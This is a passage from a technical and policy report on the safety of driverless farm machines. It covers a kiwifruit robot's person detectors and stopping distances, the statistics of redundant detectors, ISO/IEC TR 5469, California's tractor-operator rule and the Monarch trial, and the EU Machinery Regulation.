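Most of these limits are enforceable. A map can show slopes, the farmer can see snow, and a sensor may be able to estimate visibility. But the tractor can't apply the limit on tall people, because it might mistake a tall person for a tree. The farmer can't do much either, since a tall walker may cross the field at any time.

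Felske and colleagues call the example highly simplified and the algorithm imaginary, so it isn't evidence about a real tractor. But it shows how an ODD can be misused. Excluding a group of people makes the ODD match what the detector can do, without making the machine any safer for that group. For every exclusion, a reviewer should ask who or what will keep the excluded condition from occurring.

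The second example, wheat harvesting in Portugal, is better on this point. The first version of the domain allows people in the field only inside farm machinery. Scenarios with a dog walker and a group of spectators then show that other people will turn up, and that nobody can effectively prevent this in normal operation. The engineers therefore add humans to the domain, so they must show that the harvester can cope with them.

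According to Felske and colleagues, if people are part of the domain, the tests must include realistic variation in skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. A maker that considers just five kinds of clothing, four postures, three crop stages and four combinations of light and dust would have 240 combinations to test. To show a detection rate of at least 95% for each one, it would need 59 runs per combination without a missed detection, or 14,160 runs in all. At ten minutes a run, testing would take 2,360 hours, and some crop stages last only a few weeks a year.

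Happich and colleagues suggest reducing the number of tests with established methods such as orthogonal arrays, which cover every pair of conditions without running every combination. About 25 combinations would be enough here. Like SMIRK's system tests, this finds faults efficiently, such as the detector failing whenever dark clothing and dust occur together. It can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a worker in green, lying down, in tall wheat.

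## An orchard robot and the option of a conventional safety layer

A manufacturer that cannot test a learned detector enough to rely on it can try to make the machine's safety depend on a simpler, separate mechanism that engineers can assess by conventional methods. The neural network then does the skilled work, and the separate mechanism can stop the machine. A robot for New Zealand's kiwifruit orchards is a useful case for judging this idea because one of its developers published a risk assessment and counted how many people the detectors missed.

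### A 1.9-tonne robot with no standard of its own

The doctoral thesis *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) describes a robot that drives along the rows beneath a canopy of vines. It carries either arms that pick fruit or a boom that sprays pollen onto flowers. It weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and operates at up to 3 metres per second (11 km/h), so it could easily crush someone.

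No established standard applied to such a machine during the project, and ISO 18497, the standard for driverless farm machines, first appeared after it had ended. The team therefore looked at the standards for automated guided vehicles, the driverless trucks that carry goods around factories, since the robot is basically an outdoor version of one. They concluded that the trucks' safety systems could not cope with the variability of an orchard. A factory floor is flat and clear, so a truck can treat whatever its scanner picks up as an obstacle. In the orchard, weeds grow to 0.8 metres, branches hang from the canopy, and the ground can be muddy and slope by up to 20 degrees.

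That left ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine controls, which starts from a risk assessment and so can be applied to a new kind of machine. The robot could clearly cause serious crushing injuries, and people would often be nearby, so the required performance level depended on whether they could get out of the way. During development they could, because the staff knew to keep their distance and the orchard offers several escape routes, so the requirement was PL d. In commercial use, untrained people might walk up to the robot out of curiosity without knowing how it moves, which raised the requirement to PL e, or less than one dangerous failure every ten million hours.

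One judgement about bystanders made the target ten times stricter. Bell recommends seriously considering limits on who may enter the orchard, which would relax the target again, and smaller, lighter robots, which would need less protection.

ISO 13849-1 also describes standard architectures, called categories. In Category 3, two channels can each stop the machine and they check each other, so a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. Bell found that earlier farm robots fell short of this. One autonomous tractor stopped when a lidar (laser scanner) on its front detected an obstacle, with a bumper as back-up, but it needed a supervisor and a ban on public access. Another combined lidar with cameras, but every channel depended on the lidar, so one lidar fault could disable the whole system.

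### The detectors that would stop the robot

The simplest detector in the thesis counts the lidar points inside a fixed volume near the robot and triggers an emergency stop when there are too many. It does not identify the object.

Another simple detector looks for the high-visibility vests that everyone near the robot had to wear. The vests' reflective strips return so much laser light that the lidar reports them on a reserved part of its brightness scale, from 101 to 255. The software only needs to find readings above 100 and check how far away they are. Both detectors could run on a microcontroller, and a reviewer could read either program line by line.

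To test the vest detector, people put on vests and walked up to the robot while it was stationary, and threw vests at it while it was moving. It made an emergency stop in all 50 attempts, which puts the failure rate below about 6% by the formula for failure-free testing. If someone steps into the robot's path once an hour, PL e would allow less than one miss in ten million encounters.

Bell also trained several neural networks to find people, and counted the results on labelled test images and lidar frames:

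| Detector | Learned? | People found | People missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective vests, within 4 metres | No | All | 0 | 0 |
| Lidar distances, up to 10 metres | Yes | 642 | 77 | 101 |
| Lidar distances and brightness, up to 10 metres | Yes | 598 | 126 | 11 |
| Camera images | Yes | 267 | 18 | 2 |
| Camera images, people in the robot's drivable space only | Yes | 201 | 14 | 4 |

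The learned detectors missed between 6% and 17% of people in single images. A moving robot would get more chances to detect each person, although consecutive images tend to share errors, as they did with SMIRK. Of the 101 false detections in the second row, 94% were of the same rubbish bin, which did not appear in the training data. The network was wrong to detect the bin as a person, but a robot should stop before hitting a bin anyway.

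Another network classified whole camera images by whether a person was in the robot's path, elsewhere in the picture or absent. It was right for 99.4% of test images, which came from the same collection as the training images. In an orchard, it recognised people standing outside the robot's path in only 2 of 300 images. Bell suspected that these people were too small in the picture or that the training images did not reflect field conditions, and recommended against using the network.

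Bell proposes a safety system that combines six of the detection methods. Three are conventional: the vest detector and two volume checks, one using lidar and one using a pair of cameras. The other three use neural networks. All six send their results to a safety controller rated PL e, which compares them and can trigger an emergency stop. For instance, if a neural network detects a person within 4 metres and the vest detector doesn't, that person may not be wearing a vest, and the robot should stop. Bumpers, radar, stop buttons and access control would add protection.

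Learned components would therefore be part of the safety function in this design, alongside simpler ones. How much depends on them varies with the person:

| Person in the robot's path | Vest detector | Volume check | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the open in a vest | Detects | Detects | Usually detect |
| Standing in the open without a vest | Misses | Detects | Usually detect |
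| Crouching in weeds with the vest hidden | Misses | Detects only if it also stops for weeds | May detect if part of the body shows |

In the last row, the robot depends on its networks or its bumper, and this is also where a network is most likely to fail. Bell left the complete safety system to future work, so nobody has shown that it would reach PL e. Using a controller with that rating doesn't give the lidar or the networks the same rating.

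### When the sensor's range is too short

A conventional channel can only protect someone it detects before the machine has used up its stopping distance. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, that distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

For the vest detector, the range depends on the width of the reflective strip, w, and the angle between neighbouring laser beams, α. The strip must be wide enough that a beam cannot miss it:

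r = w / (2 tan(α/2))

With strips 5 cm wide and beams 0.8 degrees apart, the range is about 3.6 metres. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the detector found every vest within 4 metres and missed more of them further away.

Bell considers this range more than sufficient because the robot's maximum stopping distance was 1.4 metres. But the team measured that distance at 1.4 metres per second, less than half the top speed. If the reaction time was half a second (an assumption), the braking must have been about 1.4 m/s², which gives these distances:

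| Speed | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 m/s (11 km/h) | 1.5 m | 3.2 m | 4.7 m |
| 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) | 2.8 m | 11.0 m | 13.8 m |

At top speed, the robot would hit a stationary person whom it first detected at 3.6 metres. This result depends on the assumed reaction time, but even without that assumption, the stopping distance at top speed must be between 3.0 and 6.4 metres, so the margin is small or negative. The team could limit the robot to about 2.5 metres per second, or double the detection range by doubling the width of the strips.

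Higher speeds are harder to handle because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car at 50 km/h with firm brakes (7 m/s²) needs about 21 metres to stop. If it stopped for any object within 21 metres straight ahead, it would halt at many bends because of a parked car or a lamp post. To avoid this, it has to predict its own path and tell which objects will be in it, and the simple channel then starts to resemble the complicated one.

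### Weeds, crops and false stops

Tall plants are a problem even at low speed. A volume check that extends down to the ground would stop the robot for every 0.8-metre weed. If the engineers raise the bottom of the volume to 0.9 metres, the robot can drive through the weeds and still stop for a standing adult, but someone who has fallen or is tying a shoelace may be entirely below the volume. This compromise doesn't work in two-metre maize, because the crop is taller than nearly everyone in it.

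Radar may help because it can detect some objects through vegetation, as the robotics researcher Corke suggested in a paper that Bell discusses. A bumper also works in weeds, but it reacts only on contact, so the machine must be slow or light enough for the contact to be harmless.

Engineers could accept that the machine will stop for plants, but false stops waste working time. During a drive through an orchard, the vest detector produced no false detections in more than 20,000 lidar frames. At an assumed ten frames a second, that is about 33 minutes of driving. By the formula for failure-free testing, a test that short can't rule out a false stop every 11 minutes. If a worker needs five minutes to walk over, check the path and restart the robot, stops that frequent would take up nearly a third of the working time. At one false stop every ten hours, the loss would be under 1%, but showing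 that rate would take 30 hours of driving without a false stop.

A common remedy is to require several detections in a row. At ten frames per second, waiting for two more frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels another 0.6 metres at top speed.

False stops can also make a machine more dangerous, because people may weaken the protection to avoid them. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had added a one-second braking delay to deal with false alarms. A farmer whose tractor stops every few minutes has a similar reason to shrink the protected zone, if the controls allow it.

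### What a separate channel needs

In general, this design pairs a learned component that steers, picks or harvests with a simpler channel that can overrule it. The battery monitor described earlier is another example. The simpler channel needs to detect the danger without help from the learned component and have its own way to bring the machine into a safe state in time.

Orchard robots and tractors meet the second condition more easily than cars, because standing still is nearly always safe in a field, whereas a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. The first condition is harder for both, because no simple instrument can detect a person hidden in maize.

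ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes this arrangement among several others. In one option, a conventional back-up takes over when a monitor finds a problem. The monitor may examine the network's input, output or internal activity, and the back-up may simply switch off the power.

Out-of-distribution detectors such as SMIRK's monitor the input. According to TR 5469, simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when each input has many dimensions, as an image does. The monitor may therefore need to be a learned component too, and its makers must then justify the claim that it is independent of the network it checks. Such a monitor can reject people in unfamiliar clothes, as SMIRK's did. It can also miss a well-hidden worker in a maize field, because the photograph looks like any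 other photograph of maize. Even a perfect detector of unusual images would accept it.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to show how far each result can be trusted. One method trains several networks and compares their answers. Another, dropout, randomly switches off parts of one network and repeats the calculation. If the answers differ widely, the machine can slow down. The scores need calibration so that detections scored at 90% are right about nine times in ten. TR 5469 warns that classifiers "often fail silently" by giving wrong answers with high confidence. A person detector may also overlook someone without producing any detection, which leaves no score to examine.

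A third kind of safeguard limits what the learned component may do. Engineers define a set of safe actions, sometimes called a safety cage, and a conventional program blocks any action outside it. If the cage is too tight, the network ends up behaving much like the conventional program, and there is little point in using a network. The program must also act early, because a heavy machine keeps moving after the brakes come on.

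The best-known set of rules of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, it requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes as hard as c. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and c equal to 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be about 40 metres. Increasing the response time to one second would raise it to about 57 metres.

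An engineer can prove that cars obeying this rule won't run into the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. The proof covers the driving decision and assumes that perception is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car has no distance to check against the rules.

The value of all these safeguards depends mainly on the share of dangerous errors they catch. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor for learned components in cars and argues that, under ISO 26262, it can serve as a safety mechanism that detects the network's failures and triggers a safe state. This is a sensible way to structure a safety case, but the monitor has to catch nearly all dangerous errors. The detector from the first section misses one person in a thousand and meets one person an hour. If a monitor catches 90% of those misses, one dangerous miss remains every 10,000 hours, which is still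 a hundred times the maximum rate for PL d. The monitor would have to catch 99.9% to reach that limit. TR 5469 explains how such monitors work but gives no detection rates.

### Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

BMW's three-sensor calculation multiplied miss rates on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. The orchard robot's results show how much that assumption matters. Its camera network missed 6.3% of people and its better lidar network missed 10.7%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.7%, or about one person in 150. But the correct calculation multiplies the camera network's rate by the chance that the lidar network misses a person whom the camera network has already missed. If the lidar network misses everyone the camera network misses, the combined rate is still 6.3%. The separate test results are compatible with any combined rate from zero to 6.3%, and they can't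 be used to narrow that range because the two networks faced different test sets.

In practice, the rate at which both channels miss a person is likely to exceed the product of their individual miss rates, because some people are hard for any sensor to detect. Suppose 5% of encounters are hard, such as those with a worker crouching in weeds, and each channel misses half of the people in hard encounters and one in a thousand in easy ones. Each channel then misses 2.6% of people overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss in about one encounter in 1,500. The actual joint rate in this example is one in 80, almost entirely from the hard encounters.

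This holds even though the two channels fail independently within each group. If m stands for the miss rate in a given kind of encounter, the joint rate is the average of m², which equals

(average of m)² + variance of m

The variance is zero only if all encounters are equally difficult. For channels with different strengths, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance, and it can be negative. It might be negative for a thermal camera and an ordinary camera, because darkness blinds the ordinary camera but hardly affects the thermal one. This is a good reason to use diverse sensors, but crop leaves can block both cameras.

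Bell tried to reduce shared failures by using different sensors, algorithms and processors, and suggested building the networks in different software frameworks. Using different frameworks protects against a bug in one of them but helps less with difficult encounters. Two of the three learned methods in the proposed system also find people by segmenting camera images in the same way. If they use the same network, both will miss anyone it fails to detect.

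A camera in a different place may improve detection more than a different algorithm would. Mohamad, Avula and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines*, describe a project that will investigate whether a drone can help a driverless log carrier detect people hidden behind the terrain. The drone's camera could see over a mound that blocks every sensor on the vehicle. However, the drone adds a radio link that can fail or be attacked, and a dense canopy might also hide people from above.

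TR 5469 says teams can make networks more diverse by using different training data, labelling rules and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures. A simulation can reveal a shared weakness, but it can't rule one out unless it includes the conditions that would cause it, and SMIRK's simulator contained only eight people. Direct evidence would require testing both channels in the same real encounters. Butler and Finelli's objection applies again here, because showing a joint miss rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss.

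### Sorting AI by its job and its technology

The case for a conventional layer is stronger when the learned component has a less critical job. TR 5469 formalises this with a two-axis classification. The first axis, usage level, describes what the AI does. The examples below apply it to an orchard robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system and able to make decisions automatically | A network that triggers the emergency stop |
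| A2 | Part of a safety-related system but unable to make such decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that sets the stopping threshold |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A network that slows the robot when people are around, so that it needs fewer emergency stops |
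| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that finds ripe fruit |

The second axis is the technology class, which the draft of IEC 61508 has adopted. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I, additional methods can fill the gaps for class II, and class III has no known set of suitable methods. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

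At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs extra requirements, and according to the technical report, no adequate requirements are known for class III. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards whatever the class, and the AI may keep learning during operation, which is not allowed at the other levels. A robot whose conventional sensors reliably stop it for any person could therefore use almost any network to find fruit. If the robot needs a network to notice the worker in the weeds, that network is at level A1, and its maker must show that it belongs to class II and meets the extra requirements.

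Level D requires the AI to be separate from the system that provides protection. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns this level to an AI system that helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading, while an independent shutdown system with conventional logic protects the plant. The choice is reasonable as long as the shutdown system is sufficient by itself. If the plant also relied on operators to react correctly, a wrong forecast could delay them, and level C would be more accurate.

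The classification is only an example in a technical report, which sets no requirements. It also belongs to functional safety, whose standards mostly address faults. According to Mohamad and colleagues, machinery had no counterpart as of 2024 to ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for designs that are dangerous even when nothing is broken.

### IEC 61508 and the unfinished TS 22440

While experts were still writing the technical report, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* noted that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way would not add any. The committee later changed its plan, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on ISO/IEC TS 22440, the technical report's successor, for class II.

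The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the whole new edition. National committees voted on a draft of the software part in spring 2025, and Albania's standards body lists that part as reaching the final-draft stage on June 1, 2026.

TS 22440 is further behind. It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the page on the first part from the German standards body DIN, the requirements cover AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The first two correspond to the learned and conventional channels of the orchard robot. BSI adds that the document applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise and includes specific details on machine learning. Makers are to use it with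 the functional safety standard for their kind of machine.

Serbia's standards institute lists the third part as a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026, and the hydrogen study still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. The new IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II. If so, a robot maker with a class II network in its emergency stop would have a standard that covers the network only in combination with requirements that ISO and IEC have not yet published.

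## California's rule that a tractor must have a driver

Title 8, section 3441 of California's regulations, a workplace rule, requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it is moving under its own power. The reliability of a tractor's emergency stop therefore matters less on California farms than it would without a driver. Manufacturers have been trying to change the rule since 2018, and the dispute has mostly been about how much evidence a regulator needs before allowing a neural network to replace the driver.

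### What the rule was written for

The first version dates from about 1960, according to Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, a memo from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. The present wording dates from 1977. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* gives the full text, which has three narrow exceptions:

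- The operator may work from another position on the vehicle if it has its own controls for starting, stopping and changing speed, and usually for steering.
- Seedling planters and similar machines moving at 2 mph or less need only a control at the operator's work station that stops them immediately.
- The operator of a furrow-guided machine may walk beside it at up to 2 mph. The operator must have a good view of its path and of nearby workers, and must be within 10 feet of the controls with nothing to climb over.

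A furrow-guided tractor follows the furrow without anyone steering and cannot detect people. *Driverless Tractors* (Raven, 2001) describes how growers used these machines at harvest, often illegally. Between September 1996 and October 1997, three workers died and two suffered severe limb injuries in accidents with driverless tractors that did not meet the conditions. All five were getting on or off a moving tractor.

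Eighty-one growers asked in 1996 for permission to rely on an emergency kill switch instead of brake and throttle controls within the operator's reach. Cal/OSHA opposed the request because it did not believe the switch would be as safe. The penalties for ignoring the rule were small. Cal/OSHA issued 92 citations between 1990 and 1997, and after appeals the fines totaled $12,785, or about $139 per citation.

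These deaths are weak evidence about the safety of a tractor that has cameras and that nobody needs to board while it moves, but they do show that a slow machine can kill someone working beside it.

### Monarch's trial in two vineyards

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers filed the first petition in November 2018. The state's standards board, which writes the rules that Cal/OSHA enforces, rejected it in May 2019 after Cal/OSHA found little research on the safety of such equipment.

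Cal/OSHA then spent 19 months negotiating a temporary experimental variance with Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of 40-horsepower electric tractors. Such a variance lets an employer depart from a rule to test an alternative. The agency approved Monarch's variance on August 6, 2021, for three tractors in two vineyards. Each tractor had eight cameras and a neural network to identify people.

Under the variance, the tractor had to warn anyone 5 to 10 metres away in its direction of travel, brake for anyone within 2 to 5 metres, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres). Its top speed was 5 km/h. With the half-second reaction and moderate braking assumed earlier for a farm tractor, it would stop in about 1 metre, so the distances are sensible if the network detects the person.

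The trial had three stages. For the first 500 hours, or one year if that was longer, a trained operator had to stay on the tractor. For the next 500 hours, the operator could supervise by video from elsewhere on the site. After that, the tractor could continue under video supervision with fewer conditions. Any injury, incident or close call would block progress to the next stage.

Other conditions protected the workers but also made them easier to detect. Everyone entering the field had to wear a high-visibility vest, and nobody could lie down or sleep there while the tractor was driving itself. The trial would therefore produce little evidence of how well the detector recognizes a worker who is wearing dull clothing or sleeping between the rows.

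### How much the safety record proved

In December 2021, four months after the approval, Monarch Tractor asked the board to change the rule for everyone. Its *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021) reported 760 hours of operation with no incidents. Cal/OSHA did not let the trial move to its second stage until January 2022, so a trained operator should have been on the tractor throughout those hours.

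Berg's memo gives a different figure, 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. By the formula for failure-free testing, 590 hours without an injury rule out only rates above about one injury every 200 hours, with 95% confidence. A full-time driver at that rate would hurt someone about every five weeks. Even 1,000 hours without an injury, the minimum for both early stages, would rule out only rates above one every 333 hours.

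The detections average 69 an hour, so many were probably repeat detections of the same few people. They also include only the people the network found, so to calculate a miss rate, somebody would have to go through the video and count everyone who was there.

A record without close calls is stronger evidence than one without injuries. However, the variance defined a close call as a person having to move quickly out of the tractor's way, and it relied partly on workers to report these incidents. At the board's hearing, two members from construction unions doubted that workers would do so. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* quotes one of them, David Harrison, saying that workers on farms without union representation, like the two in the trial, are the "least inclined to stand up and speak" about a serious hazard.

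When Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial on February 17, 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field where the tractor was being tested. This was the safest option, but it defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor would avoid people. Staged encounters with dummies, as in the French protocols, could have provided some of the missing evidence without putting anyone at risk.

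Monarch's proposed rule would also have allowed much more than the company had tested. It would have covered any manufacturer's machine in any crop, without requiring the vests, the ban on lying down or the 5 km/h limit. Each manufacturer would have certified its own technology. The machine would have needed a system "capable of detecting and locating persons", wording taken from the 2018 edition of ISO 18497. The rule set no limit on how many people the system could miss.

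### The board's refusal and the reopening

The board received conflicting advice. Cal/OSHA wanted to finish the trial before anyone drafted a rule. *Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) recommended convening an advisory committee, partly because the existing rule does not specify whether someone supervising by laptop or phone is "at the vehicular controls". The proposed agenda included benchmarks for detecting workers in the tractor's path.

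The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board voted 4–3 to reject the petition on June 16, 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The board agreed with Cal/OSHA that the rule was clear and that there was still too little data (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, 2022).

Cal/OSHA began to shift its position in August 2024, when it issued a memo allowing driverless machines in fields where no workers are present. The agency reasoned that a field without employees is not a worksite under its jurisdiction (Hampton, 2025, *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*). The memo clearly permitted machines such as the GUSS orchard sprayer. One person in a pickup beside the field can supervise up to eight of these sprayers.

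In November 2024, the board agreed to set up the committee it had refused two years earlier. Its 26 members came from labour, manufacturing, farming, universities and state agencies, and first met in March 2025. By June, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) had run the headline "Little Consensus on Autonomous Committee".

Late in 2025, the board's staff set out four options, which Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes:

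| Option | What it would mean | What someone would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the machine | Only light, low-powered, slow machines could work among people | How light and slow a machine must be if it might miss someone |
| Supervise testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests | When the tests have shown enough to remove that person |
| Approve each machine | Cal/OSHA would review a machine before commercial use, and companies would report accidents and near misses | What evidence is enough, and whether new software needs a new review |
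| Take no new action | The existing rule and variances would remain | How the network's reliability should be judged in each variance |

The board's chair said no decision was imminent. In February 2026, farm groups and manufacturers took the issue to the governor's office and legislative leaders. Negotiators reached a compromise that would have allowed driverless equipment, but legislators left it out of a labour budget bill, AB 187, according to California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats*.

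The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board then scheduled a new stakeholder meeting for December 1, 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists the meeting as the first on this subject. The 1977 requirement is still in place.

### What growers and unions want

Growers say they can't find enough workers and that driverless machines would take people out of dangerous jobs. In its petition, Monarch attributes about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents, mostly rollovers. An operator who isn't on the tractor can't be crushed when it overturns, even if its detector performs badly. Monarch also argues that workers can stay out of a field while a driverless tractor sprays pesticide.

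This is the growers' best argument, but it applies most clearly to mowing or spraying an empty field, which the 2024 memo already allows. It is harder to apply to jobs such as harvesting lettuce and broccoli or laying irrigation lines, where Berg notes that employees have to walk beside tractors and trailers. Growers also want driverless carts to carry produce from pickers to a collection point. Removing the driver from these jobs protects one person but leaves several others relying on the detector.

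Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau wants to compare autonomous machines with present conditions in the fields rather than with an unachievable ideal. That is a fair test, but the board's staff found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from conventional ones.

Worker advocates want this evidence before California changes the rule. Rob Carrion, who represented an operating engineers' union on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. Advocates have also warned of job losses, which would remain a concern even if detectors improved.

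Growers reply that the rule prevents the trials that would produce the data. Shutske, a safety researcher who presented to the committee, called this a "chicken & egg" problem. Shutske proposed recording what the machines encounter over several seasons, complying with functional safety standards, and assessing risks with the people who use the machines.

The rule only partly explains the shortage. Companies can apply for a variance, though only Monarch had obtained one by late 2025. Agtonomy, which makes software for driverless farm machines, had applied in January 2025. Manufacturers can also collect data in other states.

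### Other states, and what would replace the driver

Federal workplace rules do not require an operator on a farm vehicle. They set general requirements for moving machine parts and safety training, but none specific to autonomous equipment. The California Farm Bureau says that no other state prohibits driverless farm machines. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* quotes Agtonomy's chief executive as saying that the company operates "freely" everywhere else. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the board's staff also found no binding safety rules specific to such machines.

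The Farm Bureau points out that California's restriction covers only agriculture, so similar machines can work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. The state's motor vehicle department has separate rules for autonomous vehicles on public roads, which allow robotaxis to drive through San Francisco without a human driver.

Requiring a driver makes a person responsible for noticing anyone in the tractor's path, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how reliable a neural network must be. In states with no rule, the manufacturer decides this instead of the regulator. Limiting driverless machines to empty fields also avoids the question, but somebody must make sure the field stays empty. Cal/OSHA's test for whether a field is a worksite concerns employees, so a passing walker would not make it one.

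Little has proposed allowing machines that meet international safety standards. The main standard for farm machinery, ISO 18497, does not limit how often a machine may fail to detect a person, so repealing California's rule on that basis would remove the driver without setting such a limit.

Monarch's variance contains some of what a replacement for the driver rule would need. The company had to test the detection system in the field before each working day and report any hardware or software upgrade to the neural network computer. But the variance doesn't specify how many people the network may miss, or whether a retrained network must repeat the 500 hours with an operator on board.

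## The EU Machinery Regulation and an early certificate for an AI safety function

California makes a driver responsible for noticing people. The European Union's rules for field robots and many other machines, which apply from January 20, 2027, instead allow a manufacturer to sell a driverless machine if the machine meets a list of safety requirements. For some learned safety functions, an independent organisation must confirm that the machine meets the requirements.

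These rules are in Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive. In December 2026, six weeks before the rules were due to apply, trade publications reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had certified a driverless port vehicle from Oxa, a British developer of self-driving software. The vehicle uses AI to detect obstacles and avoid collisions. The certificate suggests that an outside assessor is willing to approve a learned safety function, but almost nothing is public about how TÜV SÜD reached its decision.

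### What the law requires of a machine without a driver

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode that ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". Someone may supervise the machine remotely, but the safety functions must work without their constant attention.

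Each such machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices "intended to detect any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby that could create a risk. The risk assessment determines whether it must do both. Enclosing a greenhouse is easy, but few farmers will enclose a wheat field, so most field robots will have to detect people.

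The Regulation sets no limit on how often these devices may fail to detect someone. Under one of its general principles, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This is sensible, since no detector is perfect, but somebody still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. ISO 18497, the standard for driverless farm machines, does not specify one either.

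Under the regulation, if a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must have a complete and accurate view of what it is doing. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or indirectly, while doing so. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. In Austin, a robotaxi drove past a school bus after a remote worker answered its query incorrectly. A field robot that meets the EU requirement should not start if someone is crouching in front of it, even if its supervisor orders it to, but it can override the order only if its own sensing system has detected the person.

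Several other requirements concern software and learning:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to it.
- A log must show which versions of the safety software the manufacturer has installed since the sale, and each entry must remain available for five years.
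- Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

The version log would help an investigator identify which release a robot was running when it hit someone. But the manufacturer must provide the log and the decision data only if a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to show that the machine complies with the law. Neither record necessarily shows how often the detector misses people. If the detector missed a worker and the robot narrowly passed them, the data may show an uneventful drive, unless the robot also stored its camera images.

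### Which farm machines it covers

The Regulation excludes agricultural tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for tractors. It also excludes cars, which have their own type-approval law. Both exclusions include systems and parts designed for these vehicles, but the Regulation still applies to machinery mounted on them.

| Machine | Main EU law for its design | Do the rules for autonomous mobile machinery apply? |
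|---|---|---|
| Farm tractor, including one with a driverless mode | Regulation 167/2013 | No |
| Cultivator or sprayer that a farmer attaches to a tractor | Machinery Regulation | Only if it is itself autonomous, though the general safety requirements apply |
| Harvester or weeding robot that is not legally a tractor | Machinery Regulation | Yes, if it has an autonomous mode |
| Terminal tractor, which moves trailers in ports and yards | Machinery Regulation, in Oxa's case | Yes, if it has an autonomous mode |
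| Robotaxi | Regulation 2018/858 | No |

According to Piovaccari and colleagues, neither Regulation 167/2013 nor the old Machinery Directive addresses autonomous vehicles. The new Machinery Regulation closes that gap for robots but not for tractors. The same camera and neural network could therefore need an outside assessment on a small weeding robot but not, under the regulation, on a much heavier tractor. The camera would probably come under the regulation if a manufacturer moved it from the tractor to the boom of a trailed sprayer.

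This division makes little sense for safety, because a person in the crop faces at least as much danger from the tractor. It reflects how the EU has traditionally sorted vehicles. A machine without a cab that pulls ordinary implements is a borderline case, since it does a tractor's work but looks like a robot. Its manufacturer must establish which law applies before it can know what evidence to collect.

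The European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of non-road mobile machinery circulating on public roads* (2025) summarises Regulation 2025/14, which creates an EU type approval for mobile machinery that travels on public roads. A driverless harvester that uses public roads to move between fields may have to comply with both this law and the Machinery Regulation.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

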